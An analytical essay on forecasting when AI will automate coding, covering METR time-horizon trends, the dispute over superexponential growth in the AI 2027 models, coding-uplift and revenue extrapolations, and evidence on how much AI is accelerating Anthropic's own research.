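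GPT-2, released in 2019, had a horizon of about two seconds. An early version of GPT-4 reached five minutes, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, reached about 50 minutes. Over those six years, the horizon doubled roughly every seven months. METR concluded that if the trend also holds for real software work, AI will be able to automate many month-long tasks within five years. A working month is about 167 hours, or 200 times 50 minutes. Growing from 50 minutes to a month takes 7.6 doublings, or about four and a half years at seven months each. But among models released since 2024, the horizon had been doubling about every 3.5 months, and at that pace the same growth takes a little over two years.

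Early in 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which added longer tasks and removed some flawed ones. Most tasks behind the original calculation had taken human contractors eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they were becoming too short to test the best models. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the new doubling time at about four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for those from 2025 alone.

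Even the revised test had few tasks long enough to challenge the leading models. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimated 50% horizon of 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The top of that interval is 13 times the bottom, which is more than a year's progress at the recent pace. Readers of *METR Time Horizons* noticed that the model's 80% horizon was roughly on the trend line while its 50% horizon was well above it, which suggests that noise had inflated the 50% figure.

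The same post predicted that doubling times would lengthen during 2026 and return to seven months in 2027. It argued that AI companies had gained a temporary boost from expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a score, and that the boost would fade once this training took up a sizeable part of their computing budgets. There was no sign of this slowdown by November 2026, when METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

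### Benchmark tasks and real work

METR's tasks are less messy than most jobs. A program can score each one automatically, and none involves working with other agents. Few require the solver to economise on a limited resource, and few penalise mistakes. METR rated its original longer tasks for messiness on a scale of 0 to 16. They averaged 3.2 and none rated above 8, while writing a good research paper would rate between 9 and 15. Witkin adds in *Against the METR graph* that the human completion times come from a very small and biased sample of testers. He concludes that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers.

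The November update included tasks that require more judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These failures matter more for the research milestones than for AC, but professional coding also requires a good deal of judgement about what a vague request means and whether a result is good enough.

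Some evidence now comes from real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. A logistic curve drawn through the middle of each band gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. These horizons are rough because each is fitted to only two points, but both are far below 27 hours. Together they imply a doubling time of about five months.

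In the same reconstruction, the 80% horizon hardly changed, staying at about 15 minutes, though this is well outside the range of lengths that OpenAI reported. The result is consistent with Naam's complaint in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the 80% horizon for real work at OpenAI has grown much more slowly than the benchmark trend. He calculates that benchmark-based 80% horizons are 33 to 41 times as long as those seen in real work at OpenAI and Google.

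If a gap of this kind stays constant, the forecaster can allow for it by requiring a longer benchmark horizon. Requiring a horizon 40 times longer adds 5.3 doublings, or about 19 months at the current pace. If the gap is widening, as Naam argues, no fixed allowance is enough, because the benchmark's growth rate is then the wrong rate to extrapolate.

### Which horizon means automated coding?

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) separately guessed the 80% time horizon a superhuman coder (SC) would need in *Timelines Forecast*, an April supplement to *AI 2027*. Lifland's median was ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic's was a month and a half, with an interval from 16 hours to two years. These are working times, with 2,000 hours to the year. Lifland's median is 80 times Jurkovic's, and at the 4.5-month doubling time they both used, the horizon would take more than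 two years to grow from the lower median to the higher one.

The supplement estimates that a time horizon of six months would be enough to automate coding, if it were measured on a realistic mix of work and timed with highly motivated experts. Lifland raised this to ten years because METR's tasks are tidy and its human testers were not top experts and did not know the code they were working on. This allows for a 20-fold gap, but Naam now puts the gap at 33-fold or more.

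The AI Futures Project's December 2025 model kept this method for AC, and Kokotajlo set the required 80% horizon at three years. A few months later he cut it to one year. Kokotajlo and colleagues briefly attribute the cut to the "impressiveness of Opus 4.6". This makes sense if Opus 4.6 was more useful than its horizon would suggest, but they offer no measurement of that.

In their early 2026 update, Kokotajlo and Lifland also shortened their estimates of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months respectively. They cited the faster trend in Time Horizon 1.1, the results of three new models, and their further analysis of the data. Kokotajlo's median for AC moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. The shorter doubling time probably moved the medians more than the lower threshold did. Ten doublings take 55 months at the old rate and 40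 at Kokotajlo's new one, a difference of 15 months. Lowering the threshold from three years to one removes only 1.6 doublings, or about six months.

A plain exponential gives a later date than Kokotajlo's threshold or METR's growth rate might suggest. METR originally found that 80% horizons were about a fifth as long as 50% horizons. If that still holds, public models now have an 80% horizon of about five and a half hours. Reaching one working year would then take 8.5 more doublings, or two years and seven months at the November 2026 rate, which puts AC in mid-2029. To predict AC much sooner from time horizons, a forecaster has to assume a lower threshold, better models inside the companies than outside, or shrinking doubling times.

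*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that it is unclear whether any finite horizon corresponds to AC. An AI might complete very long, well-specified projects and still lack something a company needs from its engineers.

### The dispute over faster-than-exponential growth

Growth is superexponential when each doubling takes less time than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic considered this possible even without AI speeding up its own development. Lifland gave probabilities of 45% for superexponential growth, 45% for steady exponential growth and 10% for slowing growth. Jurkovic's figures were 40%, 50% and 10%. In the superexponential case, each doubling took 10% less time than the one before.

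Suppose the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The next takes 4.05 months, the one after that 3.6, and so on. The sum of this series is finite:

4.5 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + ...) = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

The horizon therefore becomes infinite after 45 months, ten times the length of the first doubling. In general, with a starting horizon H₀, a first doubling time T₀ and a reduction α at each doubling, the horizon after time t is

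H(t) = H₀ × (1 − αt/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − α))

On the superexponential curve, the starting horizon scales the forecast horizon but does not change the date at which it becomes infinite. The pseudonymous computational physicist titotal (2025) makes this the central criticism of the forecast in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, and reports that a Reddit user changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for a superhuman coder (SC) was still mid-2026, though the median moved to 2035 because many of the simulated futures did not use the superexponential curve.

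In the formula, the start and the threshold matter little once the curve bends. The times below leave out the forecast's separate adjustments for cost and speed, unreleased models, and AI's help with research.

| Starting and required 80% horizon | Doublings | With constant doublings | With each doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes to 1.5 months (Jurkovic) | 10 | 45 months | 29 months |
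| 15 minutes to 10 years (Lifland) | 16 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds to 10 years | 52 | 234 months | 45 months |

As titotal acknowledges, an infinity in a formula does not by itself discredit it, and the forecast uses the curve only up to the threshold. But titotal finds little reason to choose this curve over others. The supplement's main argument is that long tasks differ from each other less than short ones do. Someone who can manage a one-month project probably needs few new skills for a two-month project, while going from one day to two may be harder. By this reasoning, the step from a week to a year might be half as hard as the step from an hour to a week. Each step is about six doublings, and 0.9⁶ is 0.53, so the 10% figure fits the intuition. titotal doubts the intuition, especially for AI, because there are far more tutorials and worked examples for short tasks than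 for year-long projects.

METR's graph had 11 points, and titotal fitted two three-parameter curves to them almost equally well, so the data could not show which curve was right. One was the superexponential formula, with each doubling of the time horizon taking 8.4% less time than the last, which makes the horizon infinite before 2030. The other also bends upwards, but gives a horizon of only a few months at that date. By choosing which data points to trust and how to interpret them, titotal could produce arrival dates for a superhuman coder (SC) from mid-2026 to 2035, or no arrival at all.

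Lifland and Kokotajlo replied in the comments and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. They agreed that the choice of function was fairly arbitrary, though they found titotal's alternative less plausible than their own. They admitted that a graph they had circulated did not closely represent their model's typical path. They also dropped an argument that the shrinking delay between training and release supported superexponential growth, since the shrinking delay was, if anything, evidence against it. They disagreed that a model should include only what the data can confirm, because too little data exists for that. They first wrote that the critique would not move their overall median much, then edited the comment to say that it plausibly would. A third-party review, *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, argues that much of the dispute is about how closely a forecast's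 curves must match past data, and considers titotal too strict in several places.

Lifland had already revised the model in May 2025, after most of the critique was written, and announced the changes later. In the new version, superexponential growth could start late and was more likely at longer horizons, and the 10% was treated as uncertain. Lifland reasoned that going from a horizon of 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten. This change partly answers the nanosecond objection, because an AI with a tiny horizon would no longer have the same chance of accelerating immediately. The revision moved the time horizon model's median for an SC from August 2027 to February 2029, but most of the delay came from better modeling of diminishing returns to research.

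In a further comment, titotal asked what would physically cause the late doublings. With the original parameters, the horizon grows from 1,000 working years to 10,000 in about five weeks. Computing power and staff grow little in that time, and AI's contribution to research can't explain the growth because the model counts it separately. The objection is strongest at such extreme horizons, which are far longer than Jurkovic's threshold of a month and a half or Kokotajlo's later threshold of a year.

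That separate calculation raised the pace of research exponentially from its present value to its value at the SC milestone, even in the runs labelled "exponential". When titotal ran the formula backwards, it implied that research in 2022 ran at only about 0.6 times the baseline pace. AI would then already have made a far larger difference than the 3% to 30% that Jurkovic himself estimated. In December 2025 the supplement acknowledged a coding error in the same formula. The exponential growth was meant to apply to the multiplier minus 1, which cannot imply a past pace below the baseline. With a multiplier of 1.1 at the start and 8.5 at the end, the midpoint should have been 1.87, not 3.06. The error made the median date for an SC about nine months too early.

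Later measurements have not settled whether growth is superexponential. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration that coincided with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024, but warns that tasks whose answers are harder to check may not have sped up. The superexponential formula requires continuing acceleration, which a single jump to a faster pace does not establish. On the April 2025 curve, the doubling time would have fallen to 2.5 months by November 2026. METR's doubling time of 3.6 months looks too slow for that, but it matches the curve's average since March 2025, so the comparison depends on which months METR's trend covers. Horizons have grown about 30-fold since March 2025, which is between the 22-fold growth expected from steady doubling every 4.5 months and the 48-fold growth expected from the superexponential curve. This comparison is also rough,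 because METR changed its tasks.

### Benchmarks and gaps

In April 2025, Lifland preferred to estimate how long each thing METR's tasks leave out would take to overcome, instead of raising the required horizon to cover them all. He and Jurkovic listed these omissions and made an estimate for each, starting from the date at which AI would score 1.5 on RE-Bench, about the level of the best human. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, also supplied estimates. All the figures below are medians, in months of progress at the 2024 pace.

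| What AI still has to master | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large, complex codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Work without tests or clear instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several interacting projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to leading AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Being fast and cheap enough for an SC | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
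| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

Lifland's medians add up to 42.5 months, Jurkovic's to 32.6 and FutureSearch's to 74.6. A simulation shortened these times to account for AI's growing help with research, and gave median arrival years for a superhuman coder of 2028, 2027 and 2032, respectively.

The largest disagreement on the list is about work without reliable feedback. Lifland's estimate for this shows how the method worked. He guessed that taking away the AI's ability to make many attempts and keep the best would add 1 to 18 months. He multiplied by 2 to 10, because this was only a small part of the difficulty, and then by 10% to 50%, because AI would already have learned much of the rest from big coding projects. Jurkovic had some data, in which AI reached a given success rate 7 to 15 months later on METR's messier tasks than on its tidier ones.

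The starting date was less empirical than it appeared. Lifland and Jurkovic had fitted an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores, assuming a maximum of about 2, and it reached 1.5 during 2026. But titotal found that the simulation did not use the curve and instead used a range of dates that each forecaster had entered himself. When titotal estimated the maximum from the data instead of assuming it, the curve levelled off close to the scores AI had already achieved. Lifland and Kokotajlo answered that such a low ceiling makes no sense because known solutions score 1.0, which is a fair defence of assuming a maximum. They also agreed that the method might be better without RE-Bench.

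### Extrapolating coding uplift

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project preferred to extrapolate coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed, so the simple version of the method assumes exponential growth in the uplift minus 1:

time to AC = D × log₂((U_AC − 1) / (U_now − 1))

D is the time uplift minus 1 takes to double. Kokotajlo's medians were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20 at AC. Uplift minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, and puts AC in May 2028.

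Changing one input at a time shows how much each contributes.

| Present uplift | Doubling time | Uplift at AC | Time to AC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 months | 20 | 21 months |
| 1.04 | 5 months | 20 | 44 months |
| 1.2 | 5 months | 20 | 33 months |
| 4 | 5 months | 20 | 13 months |
| 2 | 3.5 months | 20 | 15 months |
| 2 | 10 months | 20 | 42 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 10 | 16 months |
| 2 | 5 months | 32 | 25 months |
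| 2 | 5 months | 100 | 33 months |

The threshold matters least, since raising it from 20 to 100 adds only a year. This insensitivity is the method's chief advantage over time horizons, where plausible thresholds differed by a factor of 80. The full model implies an uplift of 32 at AC. Kokotajlo and his co-authors chose a lower figure because the model leaves out the possibility that companies use AI inefficiently on coding tasks.

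The wait is proportional to the doubling time, so a 50% error in the doubling time causes a 50% error in the wait. The present uplift matters just as much, and estimates of it vary widely. Kokotajlo treated 1.04, which came from a METR study that probably understated the effect, as something like a lower bound, while a survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4. Using one figure rather than the other moves the forecast date of AC by two and a half years.

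The doubling time relies heavily on the same kind of survey. The uplift reported by Anthropic employees rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Subtracting 1 from each figure gives a rise from 0.25 to 3, which is a factor of 12 and implies a doubling time of about two months. Part of the rise came from one model, Mythos Preview, that was above Anthropic's long-term trend. Correcting for this gives a doubling time of about 3.5 months. Kokotajlo settled on 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, whose impression was that growth was slower.

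*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* argues that exaggeration by employees would not affect the doubling time unless the exaggeration had grown worse. That is true if they overstated the uplift minus 1 by a constant factor. If they instead overstated the uplift itself by, for example, 20%, the true values would be about 1.04 and 3.3, and uplift minus 1 would have grown much faster than it did in the survey answers. The calculation is also very sensitive to the early answer, because that answer is so close to 1. If the true uplift had been 1.5 at the start, the seven months would contain 2.6 doublings instead of 3.6.

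In the full model, the growth rate of uplift can change. Forecasters enter the present uplift, how fast it is rising, and how widely coding tasks vary in difficulty for AI. From these, the model calculates the level of ability at which AI could do all the coding, then simulates computing power and research to estimate when AI will reach that level. The pace increases as AC approaches and AI takes over more of the research, but it could also slow. Halstead, the third author, suggests that unreliable judgement or poor alignment (AI that does not do what its users intend) might become the obstacle to automating coding. If judgement and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill, extrapolating the past trend in uplift will give too early a date.

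### Extrapolating revenue

The third method uses the leading AI developer's annualised revenue, on the reasoning that customers pay more for AI that can do more of their work. Kokotajlo and colleagues note, for example, that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, was bringing in over $2.5 billion a year by early February 2026, nine months after its release.

The model forecasts revenue from AI ability rather than directly from the date. It measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, and in August 2026 the index was rising by about 15 points a year. The revenue forecast therefore changes if data centre construction slows or AI speeds up research. Anthropic's revenue had grown about tenfold a year for several years, but the forecasters expected this growth to slow soon and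 used median rates of five- to sevenfold a year.

The forecasters then had to guess how much the leading company would be earning when it first had an AC. If the figure is 100 times its present revenue, the company would reach it in two years at tenfold annual growth, or in just under three at fivefold. If it is 1,000 times, those periods become three years and more than four. No theory connects a particular revenue with the ability to replace programmers. A company can raise its revenue without a better model, by using more of its chips to serve customers or by changing its profit margins, and it can have an AC internally before selling any product based on it. Revenue is easy to measure, but it is the least direct of the three indicators, and the forecasters gave most weight to uplift.

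Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him nearly the same date, since he had guessed the inputs without calculating the results. He took this as a reason to be somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than three separate measurements would be, because one person with one general view of AI progress chose every threshold. Lifland, unlike Kokotajlo, had looked at the simple uplift model's results before he set his uplift inputs. The growth rates may not be independent either. *METR Time Horizons* observes that time horizons, effective compute and AI companies' revenue were all growing about tenfold a year, and leaves open whether that is a coincidence. Three months after the August forecasts, the group moved its dates sharply earlier.

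## How much is AI speeding up AI research now?

Extrapolating coding uplift requires a current value, and estimates from 2026 range from 1.04 to 12. They differ partly because AI improved a great deal over those months, and much of the remaining spread is because they measure different things.

### Four measures of the speed-up

AI can speed up coding, all of a researcher's work, the improvement of AI software, or the improvement of AI capabilities overall. The last column of this table shows how a single speed-up carries through all four.

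| Measure | What gets faster | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Coding uplift | The coding part of the work | 8 times |
| Research labour uplift | Everything that researchers and engineers do | 1.8 times |
| Progress multiplier | Improvement in AI software | 1.3 times |
| Overall acceleration | Improvement in AI capabilities, from software and computing power together | 1.2 times |

Suppose coding takes half of the staff's time. If AI makes coding eight times faster and changes nothing else, a day's work takes half a day plus a sixteenth, so the staff work 1.8 times as fast. But they also need computing power to test their ideas. A common simplification, a Cobb-Douglas function with equal weights on labour and experiment compute, makes the pace of software progress proportional to the square root of each. The square root of 1.8 is about 1.3, so software progress is about 1.3 times as fast if experiment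 compute stays the same. Now suppose software normally contributes half of AI progress and growing training compute contributes the other half. If only the software half speeds up, AI progress overall is about 1.2 times as fast.

With L for the labour uplift and s for software's usual share of progress, the last two steps are

overall acceleration = 1 + s × (√L − 1)

Saying that AI makes capabilities improve 1.7 times as fast is a much stronger claim than saying that it makes staff 1.7 times as productive. If AI made everyone at an AI company 1.7 times as productive, software would improve 1.3 times as fast and capabilities only 1.15 times as fast. For capabilities to improve 1.7 times as fast, software would have to improve 2.4 times as fast, and staff would have to be almost six times as productive.

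### Controlled trials

The cleanest evidence comes from randomised trials, of which METR's 2025 trial is the best known. IBM's Japanese-language article *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか?* describes the method. Sixteen experienced developers listed real tasks, from bug fixes to new features, in large open-source projects to which they had contributed for years. METR then randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. For those tasks, most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

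Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had done so by 20%. Nate Rush, one of the researchers, told IBM that the study had not adequately explained this gap in perception.

The tools in that trial are long out of date, and the slowdown is now of historical interest. The misjudgement still matters because so many newer estimates rely on what people think AI does for them.

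METR reported in February 2026 that, in a follow-up to its first trial, AI cut task times by 18% for returning developers and by 4% for new recruits, making them about 1.2 and 1.04 times as fast. The intervals run from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new recruits, so both are consistent with AI making no difference.

METR thinks these estimates are probably a lower bound. Some developers no longer wanted to take part in a study that might make them work without AI, and participants held back tasks they expected AI to help with most. The drop in pay from $150 to $50 an hour may have discouraged others.

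Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can greatly change the measured speed-up. Suppose a developer has five tasks that would each take ten hours without AI, and AI saves 4% of the time on four of them but makes the fifth five times faster. If the developer withholds the fifth task, the measured speed-up is 1.04 instead of 1.24. METR thinks that only a minority of developers and tasks were affected, which limits the bias, but the missing developers may include the heaviest users of AI.

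METR also found that the measurement was becoming unreliable. Developers now run several AI agents at once, so it is hard to say how long any one task took. A trial that times tasks one after another suits how people worked in early 2025 much better than how AI companies work now.

### What technical staff report

Surveys can cover more people and newer tools. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers. It asked one question about speed and three about the value of what people produced, because AI makes some work so quick that people do tasks they would previously have skipped. An engineer might use AI to spend one hour building a dashboard that would once have taken ten. If the dashboard is worth only two hours of the engineer's usual work, the speed-up is tenfold but the gain in value is twofold.

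Survey respondents reported working about three times as fast with AI. METR expects answers about speed to overstate the gain in value, and warns that people find complicated numerical questions hard to answer accurately. In the 2025 trial, developers overestimated their speed-up by about 40 percentage points. METR's own staff reported the lowest gains in the survey. They may have been more cautious because they knew about the trial's result, though their work may also benefit less from AI.

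Anthropic's staff have given much higher figures. In April 2026, the company reported a fourfold productivity gain from its model Mythos Preview, based on a staff survey. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that, taken literally, this would make Anthropic indifferent between keeping its AI and giving it up for technical employees who could each do four hours of work in every hour without burning out. A gain that large would radically shorten the author's timelines, but the post questions whether the survey shows it.

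By October the average had reached 12, double what staff had reported a few months earlier when using Mythos 5. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* attributes the figure to interviews and informal Slack polls of employees who used the company's most capable internal model.

The 2025 trial gives a rough idea of how much people might exaggerate in such answers. Developers believed they were working 1.25 times as fast as usual when they were working 0.84 times as fast, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff exaggerated by the same factor, a reported 12x gain would really be 8x, and a reported 4x gain would be 2.7x. Nobody knows whether the same factor applies to them, since it is harder to judge how long six months of research would have taken without AI than how long a bug fix would have.

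METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey in May 2026, in that case to argue that its AI was not yet dangerous. Anthropic's February risk report had concluded that models up to Claude Opus 4.6 were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey supporting this conclusion offered little evidence about the overall risk, because few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but for other reasons, including its own tests of the model.

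The review also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how AI could greatly accelerate research well before automating all of it. Asking survey respondents whether AI can replace a researcher won't detect this acceleration. Asking how much faster they work does address it, but they may exaggerate, as people did in the trial.

### Code output and automation levels

Using work records to measure AI's effect avoids asking people to imagine their job without AI. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity rather than quality.

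Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, every economic model Kwa tried implies that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' total output. Others at METR disagree.

The estimated speedup from writing more code depends on the assumptions. In a Cobb-Douglas model that gives equal weight to code and everything else a researcher does, eight times as much code multiplies research output by √8, or about 2.8. If code has a weight of only one third, output doubles. Output also doubles if code has a weight of one half but AI uses twice as many lines to do the same job.

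Kwa guessed that overall research would be twice as fast when researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. This speed-up excludes increases in computing power, so it is closer to a progress multiplier than to overall acceleration.

Anthropic has also tried to measure how much of the work AI is in charge of. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes Anthropic's prototype index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI. At level 0, AI plays no part in a task, and at level 3 it does large portions under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 it works without human involvement. Anthropic applied the scale to its internal work records, including Slack messages.

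By this measure, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work (level 4) in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work in August was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

This shows a rapid change in how Anthropic works, but the share of work automated doesn't measure how much research has sped up. If AI had made 26% of the work instantaneous and left the rest unchanged, research labour would be only 1.35 times as productive. Any larger gain must come from work that people still direct. That fits what Anthropic told METR in the autumn, that the acceleration came mainly from AI assisting researchers and much less from AI working alone.

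### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast models improve, rather than how productive the people building them are. METR did this from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, and published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and headcount, records of past algorithmic improvements, staff surveys, and counts of code and agent use, according to METR passages quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR also conducted about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR takes no payment for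 such work, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them.

The main public measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Based on all its evidence, including the confidential evidence, METR judges that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, and its staff disagreed somewhat about this.

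Including three newer unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. Both figures cover all causes of acceleration, including those unrelated to AI's help. The newer models also make it hard to argue that Mythos was a single jump and that progress then continued at its old rate. As Mowshowitz explains, one could argue this from the public models alone.

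METR was confident that training compute had not caused the acceleration. Training compute could still have been growing, but a steady contribution cannot explain why progress sped up. METR also looked for anything that might stop progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, computing power for training or experiments, or algorithmic improvements left to find. It saw no evidence of a significant bottleneck, but it was not confident in this finding because its view of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as Anthropic provided more detail.

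Readers cannot check most of this because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The terms of access let Anthropic remove any non-public information, but they also let METR say that evidence had been removed and whether its conclusions depended on it. Its conclusions did depend on the removed evidence, and METR acknowledged that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

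Anthropic's own estimate was similar, but the company described it differently. The public version of its August risk report described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the confidential version put the central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, though the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the confidential version, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

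A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it as a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". As Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company crosses the threshold when it sees capabilities improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as their fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much, provided that AI automation is a plausible cause. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) calls it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July were already past the company's early warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

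### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

The index alone cannot show why progress sped up. METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to Anthropic's use of AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Cotra thinks AI accounts for the large majority of the current acceleration.

Progress at 1.9 times the old rate contains an extra 0.9. With 80% as a working figure for AI's share, AI contributes 0.72 of that, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Splitting the acceleration multiplicatively gives 1.9^0.8, which is also about 1.7. The answer does not change much with the share. It would be 1.5 times if AI accounted for 60% of the extra progress, and 1.9 times if AI accounted for all of it. Uncertainty about the acceleration matters more. With the share at 80%, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 becomes 1.2 to 2.6.

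The formula from the start of the section converts this into a progress multiplier and a labour uplift. If software normally contributes half of AI progress, an overall acceleration of 1.72 requires software to improve 2.4 times as fast and labour to be six times as productive. If software contributes two-thirds, it must improve 2.1 times as fast and labour must be 4.3 times as productive.

Cotra applies the same reasoning to a full doubling of progress. Algorithms would have to improve two to three times as fast, and squaring this gives a labour uplift of four to nine. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Suppose a company must double its staff every year to keep its software improving at a steady pace. After a year in which AI has helped it make two years' progress, it needs two doublings of staff to handle the harder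 problems it now faces, but it has made only one. AI has to make up for the missing doubling in addition to providing the original speed-up.

Cotra compares a tenfold labour uplift to a bubble in which researchers live through ten days for each day that passes outside. Turning each researcher into a team of ten would usually achieve less, because people on a team get in each other's way and duplicate effort. Anthropic probably could not have achieved a tenfold uplift through any amount of hiring.

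Cotra notes that ten is surprisingly close to the 12 that Anthropic's staff reported. Under the same formula, a labour uplift of 12 implies an overall acceleration of 2.2 to 2.6, depending on software's share, before allowing for diminishing returns. That is higher than 1.9 but inside METR's confidence interval. If the staff exaggerated by the factor found in the 2025 trial, the true uplift is 8 and the range falls to 1.9 to 2.2.

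This agreement assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally. If labour has an exponent of 0.3 instead of 0.5, so that compute matters more, the 2.4-fold software speed-up requires staff to be about 20 times as productive. With an exponent of 0.7, they need to be only 3.6 times as productive. Whether staff surveys and benchmark growth agree therefore depends on an exponent that nobody has measured well. METR considers the surveys consistent with a doubling of the pace, but hard to interpret.

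### Reasons to doubt the estimate

The acceleration may be limited to the kind of task found in benchmarks. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that messier work may not have sped up as much. AI companies train their models on many gradable tasks, so progress should be fastest on those.

The Epoch AI analysis that dated an acceleration to 2024 offers some support for this concern, because one of its four measures showed no acceleration. That measure was based on WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that recent training had not focused on such restricted conditions. If research taste is more like WeirdML than like ordinary coding benchmarks, an acceleration of 1.9 on Anthropic's index overstates progress towards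 a superhuman AI researcher.

The make-up of the index matters for the same reason. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not find a clear account of how Anthropic's index differs from Epoch AI's. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's has more coding and agentic tasks, while mathematics has more influence on high scores in Epoch AI's. Todd considers Anthropic's index better for tracking AI's contribution to AI research, but it is a less reliable guide to whether AI is improving faster at everything else.

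The comparison also requires an accurate figure for the earlier pace. METR acknowledges that Anthropic may have understated its past progress, which would make progress in the recent year look faster than it was.

Even a correctly measured acceleration may have causes other than AI's help. Epoch AI estimates that the best scores on its index began to rise about 90% faster in April 2024, when AI could do little to help researchers. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning. A new training method can thus almost double the rate of progress without automating research, and something similar could have happened at Anthropic. More staff or more computing power for experiments could also have contributed, since METR's statement about compute refers to training. METR had data on both and still attributed most of the acceleration to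 AI, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

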